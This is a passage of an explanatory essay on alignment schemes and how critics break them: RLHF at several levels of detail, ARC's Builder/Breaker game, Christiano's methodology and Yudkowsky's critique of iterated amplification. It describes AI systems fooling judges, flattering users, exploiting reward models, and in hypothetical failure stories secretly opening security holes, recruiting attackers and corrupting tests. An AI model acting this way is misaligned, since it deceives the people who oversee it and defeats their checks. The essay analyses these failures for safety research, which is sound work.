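# How precisely an alignment scheme must be specified before it can be broken

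## What is an alignment scheme, and what does it mean to break one?

An alignment scheme is a proposed way of building or training an AI system so that it does what its designers intend. Schemes range in length from one sentence to many pages of equations and settings. A critic breaks a scheme by describing a counterexample, a situation in which somebody follows the scheme and the AI still turns out unsafe or useless. The critic and the proposer, the person who put the scheme forward, often disagree about whether the critic has broken the scheme or just one careless way of carrying it out.

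Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, not from programmers writing an answer to each question. Programmers start with a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and run a program that gradually changes the numbers to improve the outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stage of this as a loop: give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them, and adjust the model so that highly rated responses become more likely.

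The reward function is the part of the training program that does the rating, and it can be as short as one line of arithmetic. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) gives one that trains a simulated robot to do a backflip by awarding points for backward rotation, with more points the higher the robot is. It took two hours to write, and the resulting flip was less elegant than one learned from people's judgments. Most tasks are harder to score than a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula for either will often produce a robot that collects the points without doing what anyone wanted.

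Misalignment is the gap between what an AI does and what its designers intended. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery. It withdrew the update within days.

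An alignment scheme is meant to produce an AI that is safe and still useful. An AI that refuses every request harms nobody, but people who want a working product will build something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) therefore accepts a solution only if it needs little more computation than training the same AI without the safeguard. So a critic can break a scheme by showing that it is dangerous or that it needs too much computation to compete.

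### One idea at five levels of detail

The best-known form of the idea "train the AI on human approval" is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational alignment technique of the current era, used by all the leading labs. The idea can be stated as a slogan, an approach, a family of algorithms, pseudocode or running code, and a critic can raise different objections to each.

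As a slogan, the scheme is just that sentence. A critic can already object to approval as a target, because people approve of things that merely look good, so an AI trained on approval may learn to look good. The critic can't yet say how easily this happens, because the slogan leaves out who judges, what they see, how long they may think and what help they get. Each of these is an open detail, a choice that the description leaves unmade. A version of the scheme, or an instantiation, fills in all of them in one particular way.

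The worry that an AI could fool its judges is real. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI made a repair, a change meant to escape the counterexample, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that the judges could estimate depth. The slogan stayed the same. This repair won't much reassure a critic who thinks a clever enough AI can fool any judge, and nothing in the slogan settles whether that critic is right.

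Stated as an approach, the idea is to show people several outputs, ask which they prefer, and adjust the AI towards the preferred kind. A critic can now ask whether people agree about which output is better, and often they don't. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

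But a critic can't yet complain that the AI will exploit errors in a learned reward function, since the approach doesn't say that there is one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) presents an algorithm that adjusts a language model on human preferences directly, without first fitting a separate model of reward. (The paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model", so a stubborn critic might find a way to restate the complaint.)

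Christiano and colleagues describe their scheme as a family of algorithms in which three processes run side by side. The AI acts, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. A person compares pairs of short clips of its behaviour. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices and supplies the predicted reward. The reward model is needed because a person can't score all the behaviour of systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Any suitable learning algorithm will do, and the researchers used one for Atari games and another for simulated robots.

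The reward model gives each clip a total score r and turns scores into predictions with a formula:

probability that the person prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that the person picks A 73% of the time; at five points it predicts over 99%. Once the formula is written down, a critic can object that people sometimes hit the wrong button, however large the difference in scores. The researchers had noticed this and assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the five-point prediction to about 94%.

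A more serious objection at this level is that the reward model will learn something other than what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with surface features of text such as length. These features correlated with the preferences of trained models at +0.36 and with those of humans at −0.12. Extra training on examples chosen to counter the bias reduced the average mismatch by only 6.9%. Every algorithm in the family relies on a reward model, so the finding counts against all of them. But a family-level break is an argument that every version sharing some stated property fails, and this finding shows only that particular reward models went wrong. Somebody might train a better one. A critic also can't say at this level how far the AI will drift from the behaviour people judged, because the description doesn't specify what limits the drift.

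Pseudocode does say. It is a step-by-step description of a program, precise enough for a programmer to write the code from it. Ziegler and colleagues give their procedure for language models in four steps, which come to this:

1. Draw an input x, have the original language model ρ write four outputs, and ask a person to pick the best. Repeat many times.
2. Start a reward model r from a copy of ρ, and train it to predict the picks.
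3. Train a new model π, which also starts as a copy of ρ, with the algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), to earn the reward R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) for each output y.
4. Optionally, keep collecting human picks on the outputs of π and retrain r from time to time.

The second term in step 3 penalizes drift by lowering the score when π makes an output much more probable than ρ did, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

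A critic can now object to a specific step. Without step 4, the reward model learns only from the original model's outputs, but it must grade a model whose outputs have since changed. Ziegler and colleagues trained models with and without this step. For summaries of online posts, labelers preferred the model trained with step 4 in 71% of comparisons. For continuing a story in a given style, the step made no real difference. So the objection applies to summarization but not to story continuation, which nobody could have worked out from the slogan.

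Some objections at this level are trivial. For example, training reduces a quantity called the loss, and the paper's formula for the loss in step 2 lacks a minus sign. A programmer who followed the formula exactly would train the reward model to give the preferred text low scores. Any competent reader would restore the minus sign, and nobody would call the scheme broken because of the error.

Running code leaves no details open, and it can fail in ways that no reader of the four steps could foresee. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the drift penalty, so training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while keeping its text fluent. Labelers were following instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were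 asleep and found out when training had finished.

More mundane implementation choices also matter. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) lists more than 20 details that anyone reproducing the method has to get right. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), regularly cutting the model's answers short can make the reward model's scores unpredictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the implementation "part of the algorithm" because programs that share PPO's central formula can behave differently.

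Objections further down the list are easier to prove but count for less, so more detail is not always better for the critic. The sign bug is beyond dispute, but it refutes only one evening's training run. The complaint that approval rewards looking good threatens everything built on the slogan, though by itself it proves very little. An experiment on a 2019 language model also cannot show what happens when the AI is much cleverer than its judges, which is the case that worries many critics most.

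### The Builder and Breaker game

The 2021 Alignment Research Center (ARC) report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu presents the argument between the proposer of an alignment scheme and its critic as a game with rules. The proposer is called Builder and the critic is called Breaker. The report is about how to train an AI to tell people what it knows when the cameras don't show it, but the rules suit other schemes too.

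Builder proposes a training strategy. Breaker then describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Builder describes the good AI that training should produce in that world, and Breaker describes a bad AI that it could produce instead. Builder may dispute Breaker's story by asking for more details and finding a contradiction in them, or by arguing that training would produce the good AI. If Builder wins the dispute, Breaker has to find a new counterexample. If Breaker wins, Builder needs a new strategy, though in practice Builder often gets to revise the description of the good AI first.

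The robot hand example fits this pattern. Builder proposes to train the robot on people's approval of a video, hoping it will learn to grasp the object. Breaker supposes that there is only one camera and that the judges can't see depth, then describes a robot that earns the same approval by holding its hand in front of the object. Builder can hardly call this implausible, since it happened, and so has to respond with a fix like the white lines.

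Breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. The strategy must work in every test case that is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, however improbable. The report's goal is to find methods that keep working as AI systems become far more capable, and it raises the concern that the warning signs of a failure may come too late.

For the report's own problem, Breaker must also argue that the AI understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer and knew it was wrong. Breaker can use a case where a thief quickly swaps a diamond for a fake, but not one where the thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, because it is then no longer clear what the right answer would be. The authors also avoid counterexamples like an AI that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". Their strategy as written doesn't exclude such an AI, but they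 think ordinary training methods would.

In the report's version of the game, Builder starts with a high-level idea that could be the basis of many strategies, and Breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. Builder adds detail only if Breaker has trouble, and the added detail is supposed to make Breaker's job easier. Either player may stay vague as long as they could be more precise if needed, much as a mathematician leaves a proof informal. If nobody can make a vague counterexample precise, that suggests Breaker has claimed too much. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, another account of the game, describes the players as partners.

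The game's inventors hope it will end with either a strategy that seems to work on paper and is ready for testing, or a test case that defeats every strategy they can think of. When the Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new strategies, it could still describe a way for each strategy it had thought of to fail. The method is fast because Breaker can rule out most ideas before anyone writes code. But the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method may miss strategies that would work because of how real AI models happen to be built.

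A 2023 post, *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk*, adapts the game for people who want to train their judgment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most tasks. The reader writes down a proposal, perhaps only a paragraph long, and then looks for one or two realistic flaws that break it. The post's example is an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so supposedly has no reason to act against anyone. The flaw is that six months later a rival lab may build an AI that does act, and the proposal does nothing to prevent that. The repair is to ask the oracle which research is dangerous and how to persuade the rival to stop. The post advises starting over once repairs have left the plan with "37 hoops" to jump through.

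On this account, the search for flaws is complete when the reader has become much more pessimistic about the exact proposal, though they may still be optimistic about the general idea. This is sensible advice for an exercise, since the oracle's first version deserved to be rejected and the second might be better. But it also lets a proposer keep defending the general idea however many versions fail.

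There is one more difference from ARC's game, and it matters when the players are two people who disagree. In ARC's game Builder fills in the missing details. In the exercise that job belongs to the search for flaws: take the weakest part of the proposal and make it as detailed as possible. Somebody who plays both parts can't accuse the other side of getting the details wrong. A proposer facing a real critic can, and the argument then tends to go like this:

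1. The proposer suggests making AI safe by training it on human approval.
2. The critic supposes a judge who watches one camera for a minute, and shows how the AI would fool that judge.
3. The proposer replies that nobody suggested such a judge, and that a better version would escape the problem.
4. The critic asks to see the better version, and the proposer answers that the details are still open.

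## Does breaking one version refute the scheme?

Both people in that exchange can be right. The proposer claims that some version of the scheme works, and the critic has shown that some version fails. These claims are as compatible as "some mushrooms are edible" and "this mushroom is poisonous". To refute the proposer's claim, the critic would have to show that every version fails, and to prove it, the proposer would have to produce a version that works. By step 4 neither has done so.

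How much a broken version counts against the others depends on why it failed. One way to find out is to change the detail that the critic filled in and check whether the failure is still plausible. For example, the AI that fools a judge who watches one camera for a minute might not fool a judge who has two cameras and an hour. In that case, the critic has found a good reason to give the judge more cameras and time, but hasn't shown much about training on approval. If the AI could fool the better-equipped judge just as easily, the failure didn't depend on those limits, and the critic has the beginnings of an argument against the whole scheme.

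### Two meanings of "a better version exists"

The reply that a better version would escape the problem is clear enough while there is only one problem. Once there are several, it could mean either of these:

- For every objection, there is a version that answers it.
- There is one version that answers every objection.

The wording is nearly the same, but the claims are very different. Every lock has a key that opens it, and it doesn't follow that one key opens every lock. In symbols, with v for a version, o for an objection and A(v, o) for "v answers o", the claims are:

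∀o ∃v A(v, o)

∃v ∀o A(v, o)

The lower claim implies the upper one. Logicians call the reverse inference a quantifier shift, and it is a fallacy.

Somebody who actually builds the AI has to pick one setting for each open detail and can't switch settings to answer different critics. They need a joint setting, one choice of all the open details that answers every known objection together. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this kind of problem about the open variables in a scheme called iterated amplification.

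Honest people can miss the difference, because objections tend to arrive one at a time. The proposer answers each one correctly with a sensible adjustment, but nobody checks whether the adjustments are compatible.

### An invented example: 10,000 hours of judging

In this fictional example, a proposer wants to train an AI on careful human judgments, and the developer has 10,000 hours of the judges' time available. The scheme doesn't specify the number of hours h that each judgment takes or the number of judgments n, but h × n can be at most 10,000.

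Ana objects that judgments made in under 8 hours miss hidden harm. The proposer suggests spending 8 hours on each of 1,000 judgments, or 8,000 hours in total. Ana has shown that quick versions of the scheme fail, which matters to anyone planning to use one, but she hasn't shown that every version does. The 8-hour version answers her objection, though it may still fail, since nobody has asked whether 1,000 judgments are enough.

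Ben then objects that training needs 5,000 judgments. The proposer suggests spending one hour on each, or 5,000 hours in total, which is also feasible and answers Ben's objection. The proposer has now given a feasible answer to every objection raised, but this last answer relies on the one-hour judgments that Ana objected to.

| Hours per judgment | Judgments | Total hours | Answers Ana | Answers Ben | Affordable |
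|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | yes | yes | no |

If Ana and Ben are both right and the budget is fixed, no version works. This is a much stronger claim than either critic could make alone, because it covers every setting of the two open details, including settings nobody has suggested. The proposer can therefore no longer just say that a better version would work.

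The proposer can still dispute the numbers and argue that a better version exists, but that claim can now be checked. At 8 hours each, the developer's budget covers 1,250 judgments. Spread over 5,000 judgments, it allows 2 hours each. So the proposer has to show that training needs only a quarter of Ben's number, show that judges can spot hidden harm in a quarter of Ana's time, or find four times the budget. A combination would also work, such as 2,500 judgments at 4 hours each.

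Suppose later work cuts the need to 1,250 judgments. At eight hours each, they take exactly 10,000 hours, so a joint setting exists. The proposer can now say that Ana's and Ben's objections don't defeat the scheme even together, but not that the scheme is safe. This version has no spare hours, so a new critic could break it by showing that two judges must examine every case, which would double the hours needed.

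Whether Ana and Ben were wrong before depends on what the later work was. If the scheme had always left the choice of training method open, a working version existed but nobody knew about it, and Ben's number was true only of the methods he knew. If the later work added an ingredient that the scheme never included, the critics did break the old scheme, and the proposer now has a new one. People may argue about this for a long time because it determines who gets the credit, but the answer makes no difference to a developer who had to decide before the improvement, when nobody could offer a version that worked.

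Real disputes rarely come with numbers to multiply, but a proposer can still write down all the current settings in one place, and a critic can ask for that. The Alignment Research Center built a similar demand into its prize contest. An entry had to handle every counterexample the organisers had described by then, including any they had posted in the comments. A strategy that required a new counterexample to break earned $5,000. One that ARC hadn't considered, and that looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, earned $50,000.

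The contest also required a strategy to work in a world where all the listed difficulties occur at once, unless the entrant could show that they can't occur together. This is harder than handling each difficulty separately. For example, a strategy for getting honest answers might penalize complicated or slow ways of answering. The penalty on complexity fails if honest answering is more complicated than the alternative, and the penalty on slowness fails if it is slower. Each penalty might still work where only the other fails, but neither helps if honest answering is both more complicated and slower.

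### Christiano's way of working

Paul Christiano worked on both the 2017 human-feedback experiments and ARC's 2021 report. His *My research methodology* (2021) describes a method that avoids much of the dispute over versions. It is essentially the Builder and Breaker game with one researcher playing both parts. He most wants to rule out an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction.

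When an algorithm is vague, Christiano treats it as a family of algorithms. His procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Take a family that has no known failure story, and try to tell one that covers the whole family.
2. If that doesn't work, add detail to the algorithm and try again.
3. If a precise algorithm survives, implement it and see how it works in practice. Christiano regards this as the last step in making it precise.
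4. If every algorithm looks doomed, use the failure stories to design a new one.
5. If no new algorithm comes to mind, add detail to the failure stories and look for contradictions. This may also reveal an assumption about the world that would exclude a story.
6. If the stories hold up, try to combine them into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible.

The critic starts with the whole family of versions, so breaking a weak one isn't enough to refute the scheme. But if the critic can't find a failure because the scheme is too vague, the next step is to make the scheme more specific.

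Christiano works through an example called imitative generalization. Ordinary training searches for the internal model that best predicts some data, such as the next frame of a video, and people may not understand the model it finds. Imitative generalization would search for a model that people can understand and use to make the predictions themselves. The hope is that they could then tell from the model whether somebody had hacked the camera. The idea leaves open what form these models take, how to search through them and which ones to treat as likely before seeing the data.

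In Christiano's failure story, the AI models the world as atoms. It simulates them and reads the video directly from the simulated computer that stores it, without needing concepts like "person" or "camera". Facts connecting the atoms to people and cameras would lower the model's prior probability without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out. The resulting model predicts the video but is useless to people trying to work out what happened.

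Then Christiano found a contradiction in his own story. A computer can't run a detailed simulation of the atoms in a world that includes that same computer, so the original counterexample failed. But he decided the problem survives in a more complicated story, where the AI takes shortcuts yet still thinks in concepts that are lower-level than people's or alien to them. He thought this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

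Critics also repair their objections. A critic who says a better version of an objection exists should have to describe it, just as a proposer should for a scheme, and Christiano did. Even that may not end the argument. A commenter asked why the people in the story wouldn't notice that they couldn't predict the things they cared about, and tell the AI to search again. That is a reasonable suggestion for a proposer to make, but it adds a step to the algorithm, and somebody would have to explain how people would test the model and whether the search would ever find one that passes.

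Another comment on *My research methodology* compares the procedure to a technique from computer science. The researcher keeps a list of counterexamples, finds a proposal that handles all of them, looks for a new counterexample, adds it to the list and repeats. Each round is easier than the whole problem, because the researcher only has to find either a proposal that handles a short list or a single world that breaks one proposal. The list also prevents the mistake in the hours example. Without it, the proposer could move from one hour to eight and back forever while feeling that they were making progress.

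### How much detail does a failure story need?

Critics can be vague too. The vaguest failure story is that the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened. That story could be told about any scheme, including one that would work.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised the problem in a discussion with Christiano under the post. Shah's main worry is that designers can't fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns, and he could make that objection to any scheme. He offered a template in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, and then that circumstance occurs. Shah wasn't sure how Christiano's own stories were more concrete than this template.

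Christiano answered that he starts from roughly that point, but then asks why that rule would lead the AI to kill people in that circumstance. He considers a story plausible only if all its details can be filled in plausibly. He would first describe the kind of model that training had produced, which must behave well in training but could do harm elsewhere. Then he would try to refute the story by finding another model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. If there is one, the critic has to explain why training didn't produce it.

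In outline, the failure story for training on human approval is that the AI understands the world better than its judges do, and it finds a plan that looks wonderful on camera while it secretly gathers resources to keep up the illusion. *My research methodology* suggests several ways to add detail to this story. The AI might set up configuration files that create security holes people can't understand, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Or the designers might have wanted a new computing cluster, and the AI corrupts the tests that estimate the cluster's performance. The critic could also specify the algorithm more closely, down to the share of the budget that goes to human evaluation. Each added detail is another chance for the story to contradict itself or something people know about the world.

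Concrete stories also sound stranger than vague ones. The critic includes the email as an example of how the story could end, not as a prediction. A proposer who finds it far-fetched would still have to show that no other ending works either.

A computer scientist can write down every point and line of a network on which an algorithm runs slowly, but no critic of an alignment scheme can write down everything about a world in which it fails. Christiano can't fill in a billion numbers inside an AI one at a time, so he adds detail a limited number of times and then accepts that the story seems plausible. Christiano and colleagues also point out that most facts, such as who is president, make no difference to their counterexamples. But their counterexamples do treat a person's understanding of the world as a simple network of linked facts, and they grant that Builder may object if this leaves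 out something important about how people learn. Breaker then has to supply a test case that includes it.

Shah still thought that the method took a lot of intuition and that he couldn't apply it himself, and Christiano agreed that it involves discretion. That discretion is a nuisance when one researcher plays both parts. It is a bigger problem when two people who disagree take one part each, because each can decide that the other's story needs more detail and that their own has enough.

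### Who bears the burden of proof?

The critic can argue that the burden belongs to the proposer, because the proposer can meet it with a single version that works. The critic would have to break every version, which is impossible when even one open detail, like the length of a judgment, has endlessly many settings. If the proposer can answer each break with "not that version", the scheme can never be refuted.

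The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If people wrongly reject a scheme, they lose a good idea that somebody may come back to later, whereas wrongly accepting it may lead them to build an AI that deceives them. Christiano treats a critic's failure story as plausible until somebody proves it implausible.

One commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs would fall down, yet anyone could reliably win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stay up. Engineers don't pick designs at random, so the many bad designs are no reason to expect the next bridge to collapse. Another commenter replied that this argument relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that stands, and that nobody could do the equivalent in alignment. I think the second commenter is right that designers have to go first, since engineers earned people's trust by building bridges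 that stood.

The proposer also has a good case. Every idea starts out vague, and people have to work on it before they can specify it fully. A counterexample to one setting is also weak evidence against settings that work for different reasons. And the game's worst-case rule is so strict that a scheme that breaks under it might still work in practice. Christiano gave only a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that survives every story he could tell.

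One commenter thought that alignment researchers are too reluctant to state an assumption and move on. The commenter had designed an AI with three safety interlocks, which make it easier for people to keep control, and admitted that someone can always construct a very unlikely story in which the design fails. The commenter proposed stating openly that a particular failure is very unlikely, then testing that claim with simulations and experiments. This seems fair to both sides, because it gives the critic a definite claim to attack. Some questions need experiments anyway. Christiano expects that a scheme's success may depend on whether a safeguard makes training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive, which nobody can work out on paper.

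The burden of proof should depend on what each person claims. Someone who proposes that an idea deserves a year of work should give a reason for hope and list the known objections. Claiming that the scheme would make an AI safe requires a single version that answers all of those objections. A critic can show that one version fails by giving one coherent story of how it does. To show that the whole idea is hopeless, the critic needs a break that works against every version, which is much harder to find. Many of these arguments go wrong because someone proves the weaker claim and then asserts the stronger one.

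The Alignment Research Center's contest divided the work in a similar way. Entrants could submit a very broad idea if they also supplied a new counterexample that defeated the whole category. Otherwise, the center wanted a description precise enough that readers could see how to implement it without wondering whether that was what the entrant meant. Entrants could also submit a broad idea with one specific version attached.

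If critics run out of failure stories, the proposer still has more to prove. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that he was asking for a scheme that nobody can imagine failing, which is a weaker standard than a scheme that can't fail. Christiano replied that the difference hardly matters until somebody has such a scheme. He would then try to explain why it is impossible to come up with a failure story, and a good explanation might amount to a strong argument for safety. At best he expects some convincing arguments, rather than a literal proof, and several years of failed attempts to break the scheme. He thinks experiments could still reveal a failure that nobody had thought of.

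## What happened when iterated amplification was attacked with its details unsettled?

Iterated amplification is Paul Christiano's scheme for training an AI on tasks that are too hard for people to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People may judge the designs poorly, and finding out how a real system performs takes about ten years. Christiano proposed letting a person work with many copies of an AI, then training the AI to match what the group can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked the scheme in 2018 while many of its details were still unsettled, and Christiano answered him point by point.

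### How the scheme is supposed to work

The 2018 paper describes a version for answering questions. H is a person and X is the AI:

1. Give H a hard question.
2. H breaks it into smaller questions and gives each one to a copy of X.
3. H uses the copies' answers to answer the original question.
4. After many questions, train X to give the group's answers by itself.
5. Go back to step 1 with the improved X.

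Steps 1 to 3 are called amplification and step 4 is called distillation. For example, suppose X can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. H asks one copy of X how to measure this, another how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), and another how much sugar does (2 kilograms). H can now answer the question, and after training, X can answer it without H.

At first X answers at random, so H is working alone and X learns to copy H's simplest answers. If H always asks five smaller questions and the copying loses nothing, X can do the work of one person after the first round, a team of 6 after the second and a team of 31 after the third. After n rounds the team has 1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5ⁿ⁻¹ members, which is about 2.4 million when n is 10. The teamwork doesn't need to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

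The argument for safety works like a row of dominoes. Start with an X that people can trust, then show that two things hold in every round:

- If X is safe, H working with copies of X is safe.
- If that group is safe, the new X that learns to reproduce its answers is safe.

The outline doesn't specify how long H works on a question, how clever H is, how closely X must copy the group, or how much of a question H sees. Christiano and colleagues had to make some choices to run an experiment, but they still mention another way to do step 4, in which X gets a reward that depends on the group.

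### The complaint about the variables

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, 2018) summarizes his objections, with Christiano's comments inserted. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's answers dealt with part of a problem but seemed to make others worse. He couldn't see any "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work.

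Yudkowsky admitted that he might be criticizing a straw version of Christiano's scheme, and he didn't claim that he could state Christiano's view well enough to pass for a supporter. According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, people who didn't work on the scheme were often confused about it, and no explanation of it was both complete and easy to understand.

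Because the details were unsettled, Yudkowsky often argued against several versions in turn, such as one with perfect copying and one with imperfect copying. Christiano thanked him for giving the scheme the benefit of the doubt. This is a good method for a critic who doesn't know which version the proposer has in mind, though it makes the critique long.

An earlier critique, *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, had made a related complaint about ALBA, an early form of the scheme. It said that each of ALBA's main parts could plausibly work, but that nobody understood any of them well enough to prove it would. Christiano replied that he expected to change the approach many more times and didn't expect to be stuck with arguments as weak as the current ones.

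### People who work for one day

Yudkowsky first objected to the claim that a group of safe agents is itself safe. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other agents, without anyone understanding the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who speaks only English follows instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. The room as a whole understands Chinese, although the man doesn't. He can't use the room to order the food he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky argued that good people likewise can't make a machine good by operating it if they don't understand it.

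Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that safe parts always make a safe whole. He thought an AI becomes dangerous when some process inside it optimizes for the wrong thing, so he wanted to start with weak agents that don't do this and combine them into something more capable without introducing such optimization. This gave Yudkowsky the narrower assumption he had asked for, but nobody had shown how to satisfy it. Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out harmful optimization between them, in which case "we're back to square one".

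Christiano had also challenged Yudkowsky to name something the system couldn't do. Yudkowsky imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by the end of their one day. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how quickly slopes change without writing out the Hessian, an enormous table of second derivatives. He chose it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone who doesn't understand calculus use it in a design. The workers might still produce the invention by following a procedure blindly, but then how good they were would matter no more than the goodness of an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

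Christiano had posed almost the same puzzle himself in 2016, so this choice of workers is less unfair than it may sound. He asked how people who had never encountered calculus, and had one day each, could together write a very good textbook on general relativity, which he thought sounded hard.

Christiano responded to Yudkowsky by proposing an experiment. It would have to use simpler tasks, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the AI of the time, and he wanted Yudkowsky to say more precisely what he expected to fail. He thought they disagreed about how far people can divide thinking into separate pieces. Proposing an experiment was fair, since neither could settle that question by argument, but it doesn't explain how the workers would invent the method.

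The most obvious repair is to give each worker more time. Yudkowsky agreed that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But as he understood the scheme, the working time had to be short because training needs many examples, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. A million examples take a million working days at one day each, and about 30 million at a month each. This is the same conflict as between Ana's longer judgments and Ben's more numerous ones. Christiano kept the working time short and argued that people would still eventually reach good enough answers, but if he is wrong, the scheme needs a way to give them more time.

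Making the workers less clever doesn't help either. Yudkowsky understood that a realistic version would start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel. He also worried that if the whole system became much cleverer than its members and learned to win their approval, it would manipulate them.

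### How exact must the copy be?

Yudkowsky was excited by the scheme's use of copying, because an AI that is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person is exactly as trustworthy as that person. An AI that learns to earn the person's approval may be less trustworthy, because it might find a way to win approval for bad behaviour.

But perfect copying is very hard. In Yudkowsky's example, it is harder to build a program whose moves a scholar can't tell from those of Shusaku, a famous Go player, than one that could beat him. A person is cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could copy people perfectly would probably have to be more intelligent than they are, so somebody would have to build and control that dangerous AI before they could use the scheme.

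The alternative is to accept a worse copy. Yudkowsky replied that whether such a copy is safe depends on how it is worse. A copy exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent is probably still safe. But if all anyone knows is that a human judge can't tell the copy from a person, it may have any harmful property the judge can't detect.

Christiano agreed that perfect copying wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He wants copies that may make many mistakes but don't pursue anything harmful, so that an AI can be much less intelligent than the people it learns from and still be safe. This reply settles an open detail, so a critic can no longer refute the scheme by showing that perfect copying is impossible. But Christiano has also given up the guarantee that made Yudkowsky hopeful, and now needs another way to make sure that an imperfect copy is harmless.

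### Getting a result and nothing else

Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose a team trains an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. The team can run each program to check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Solving the cube is easy to score in training, but nobody knows how to write a score for the absence of every possible hidden behavior. A less careful team could ignore hidden behaviors and finish sooner. Yudkowsky thought that such difficulties could together add two years to a safe project.

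Christiano proposed to solve the problem in two steps:

- In informed oversight, a smarter AI checks the actions of a weaker one. It also gets some insight into how the weaker AI thinks, perhaps because the two share parts of the same network.
- Reliability means making sure that the AI won't behave terribly in some unusual situation. Researchers might search for situations where it is likely to go wrong, prove that it won't, or understand its inner workings well enough to see why it won't.

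He called both of these hard problems and said he needed solutions to them as well as amplification. If Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed. His answer makes clear what would count as a break, and it also shows how much of the scheme was still missing.

The smarter AI is supposed to come from amplification. H can check the first weak X, then H and several copies of that X can check the next one, and so on. Each check uses an AI from an earlier round, so the process isn't circular. But the group must stay smarter than the model it is checking, and the challenge about Hessian-free optimization puts that in doubt. If short-lived workers can't jointly understand advanced ideas, they can't check an AI that uses them.

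Yudkowsky also recalled an older suggestion for getting a trustworthy copy. The developer would train a million different AIs to predict what a person would do, in the hope that at least one would be honest. Whenever the AIs disagreed, the developer would ask a real person and discard the ones that were wrong. The scheme would then need about a million times the resources. Yudkowsky estimated, without being sure of the calculation, that the tests might also take 14 million days of human thought, or about 38,000 years.

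Christiano answered that he had never considered this technique essential, and had listed it as one possibility when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. He had since become quite pessimistic about it. He thought clever mathematics could greatly reduce the number of tests, but agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one would almost certainly be fatal. He now preferred methods for verifying an AI's behaviour and looking inside it.

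### Do the replies fit together?

The table puts the main objections side by side, with the effect of each reply on the others.

| Objection | Open detail | Christiano's reply | Does it make another objection worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good workers can run a harmful system that none of them understands | How the workers combine their efforts | Combine them without introducing harmful optimization | No, but somebody has to be able to recognize harmful optimization |
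| Workers with one day each can't reach advanced ideas | How long each worker has | Short-lived workers can reach good enough answers; test this on simple tasks | Keeping the day short makes it harder for any worker to see the whole picture |
| Only a dangerously clever AI could copy people perfectly | How exact the copy must be | Copies can be imperfect | Yes, an imperfect copy may contain hidden extras |
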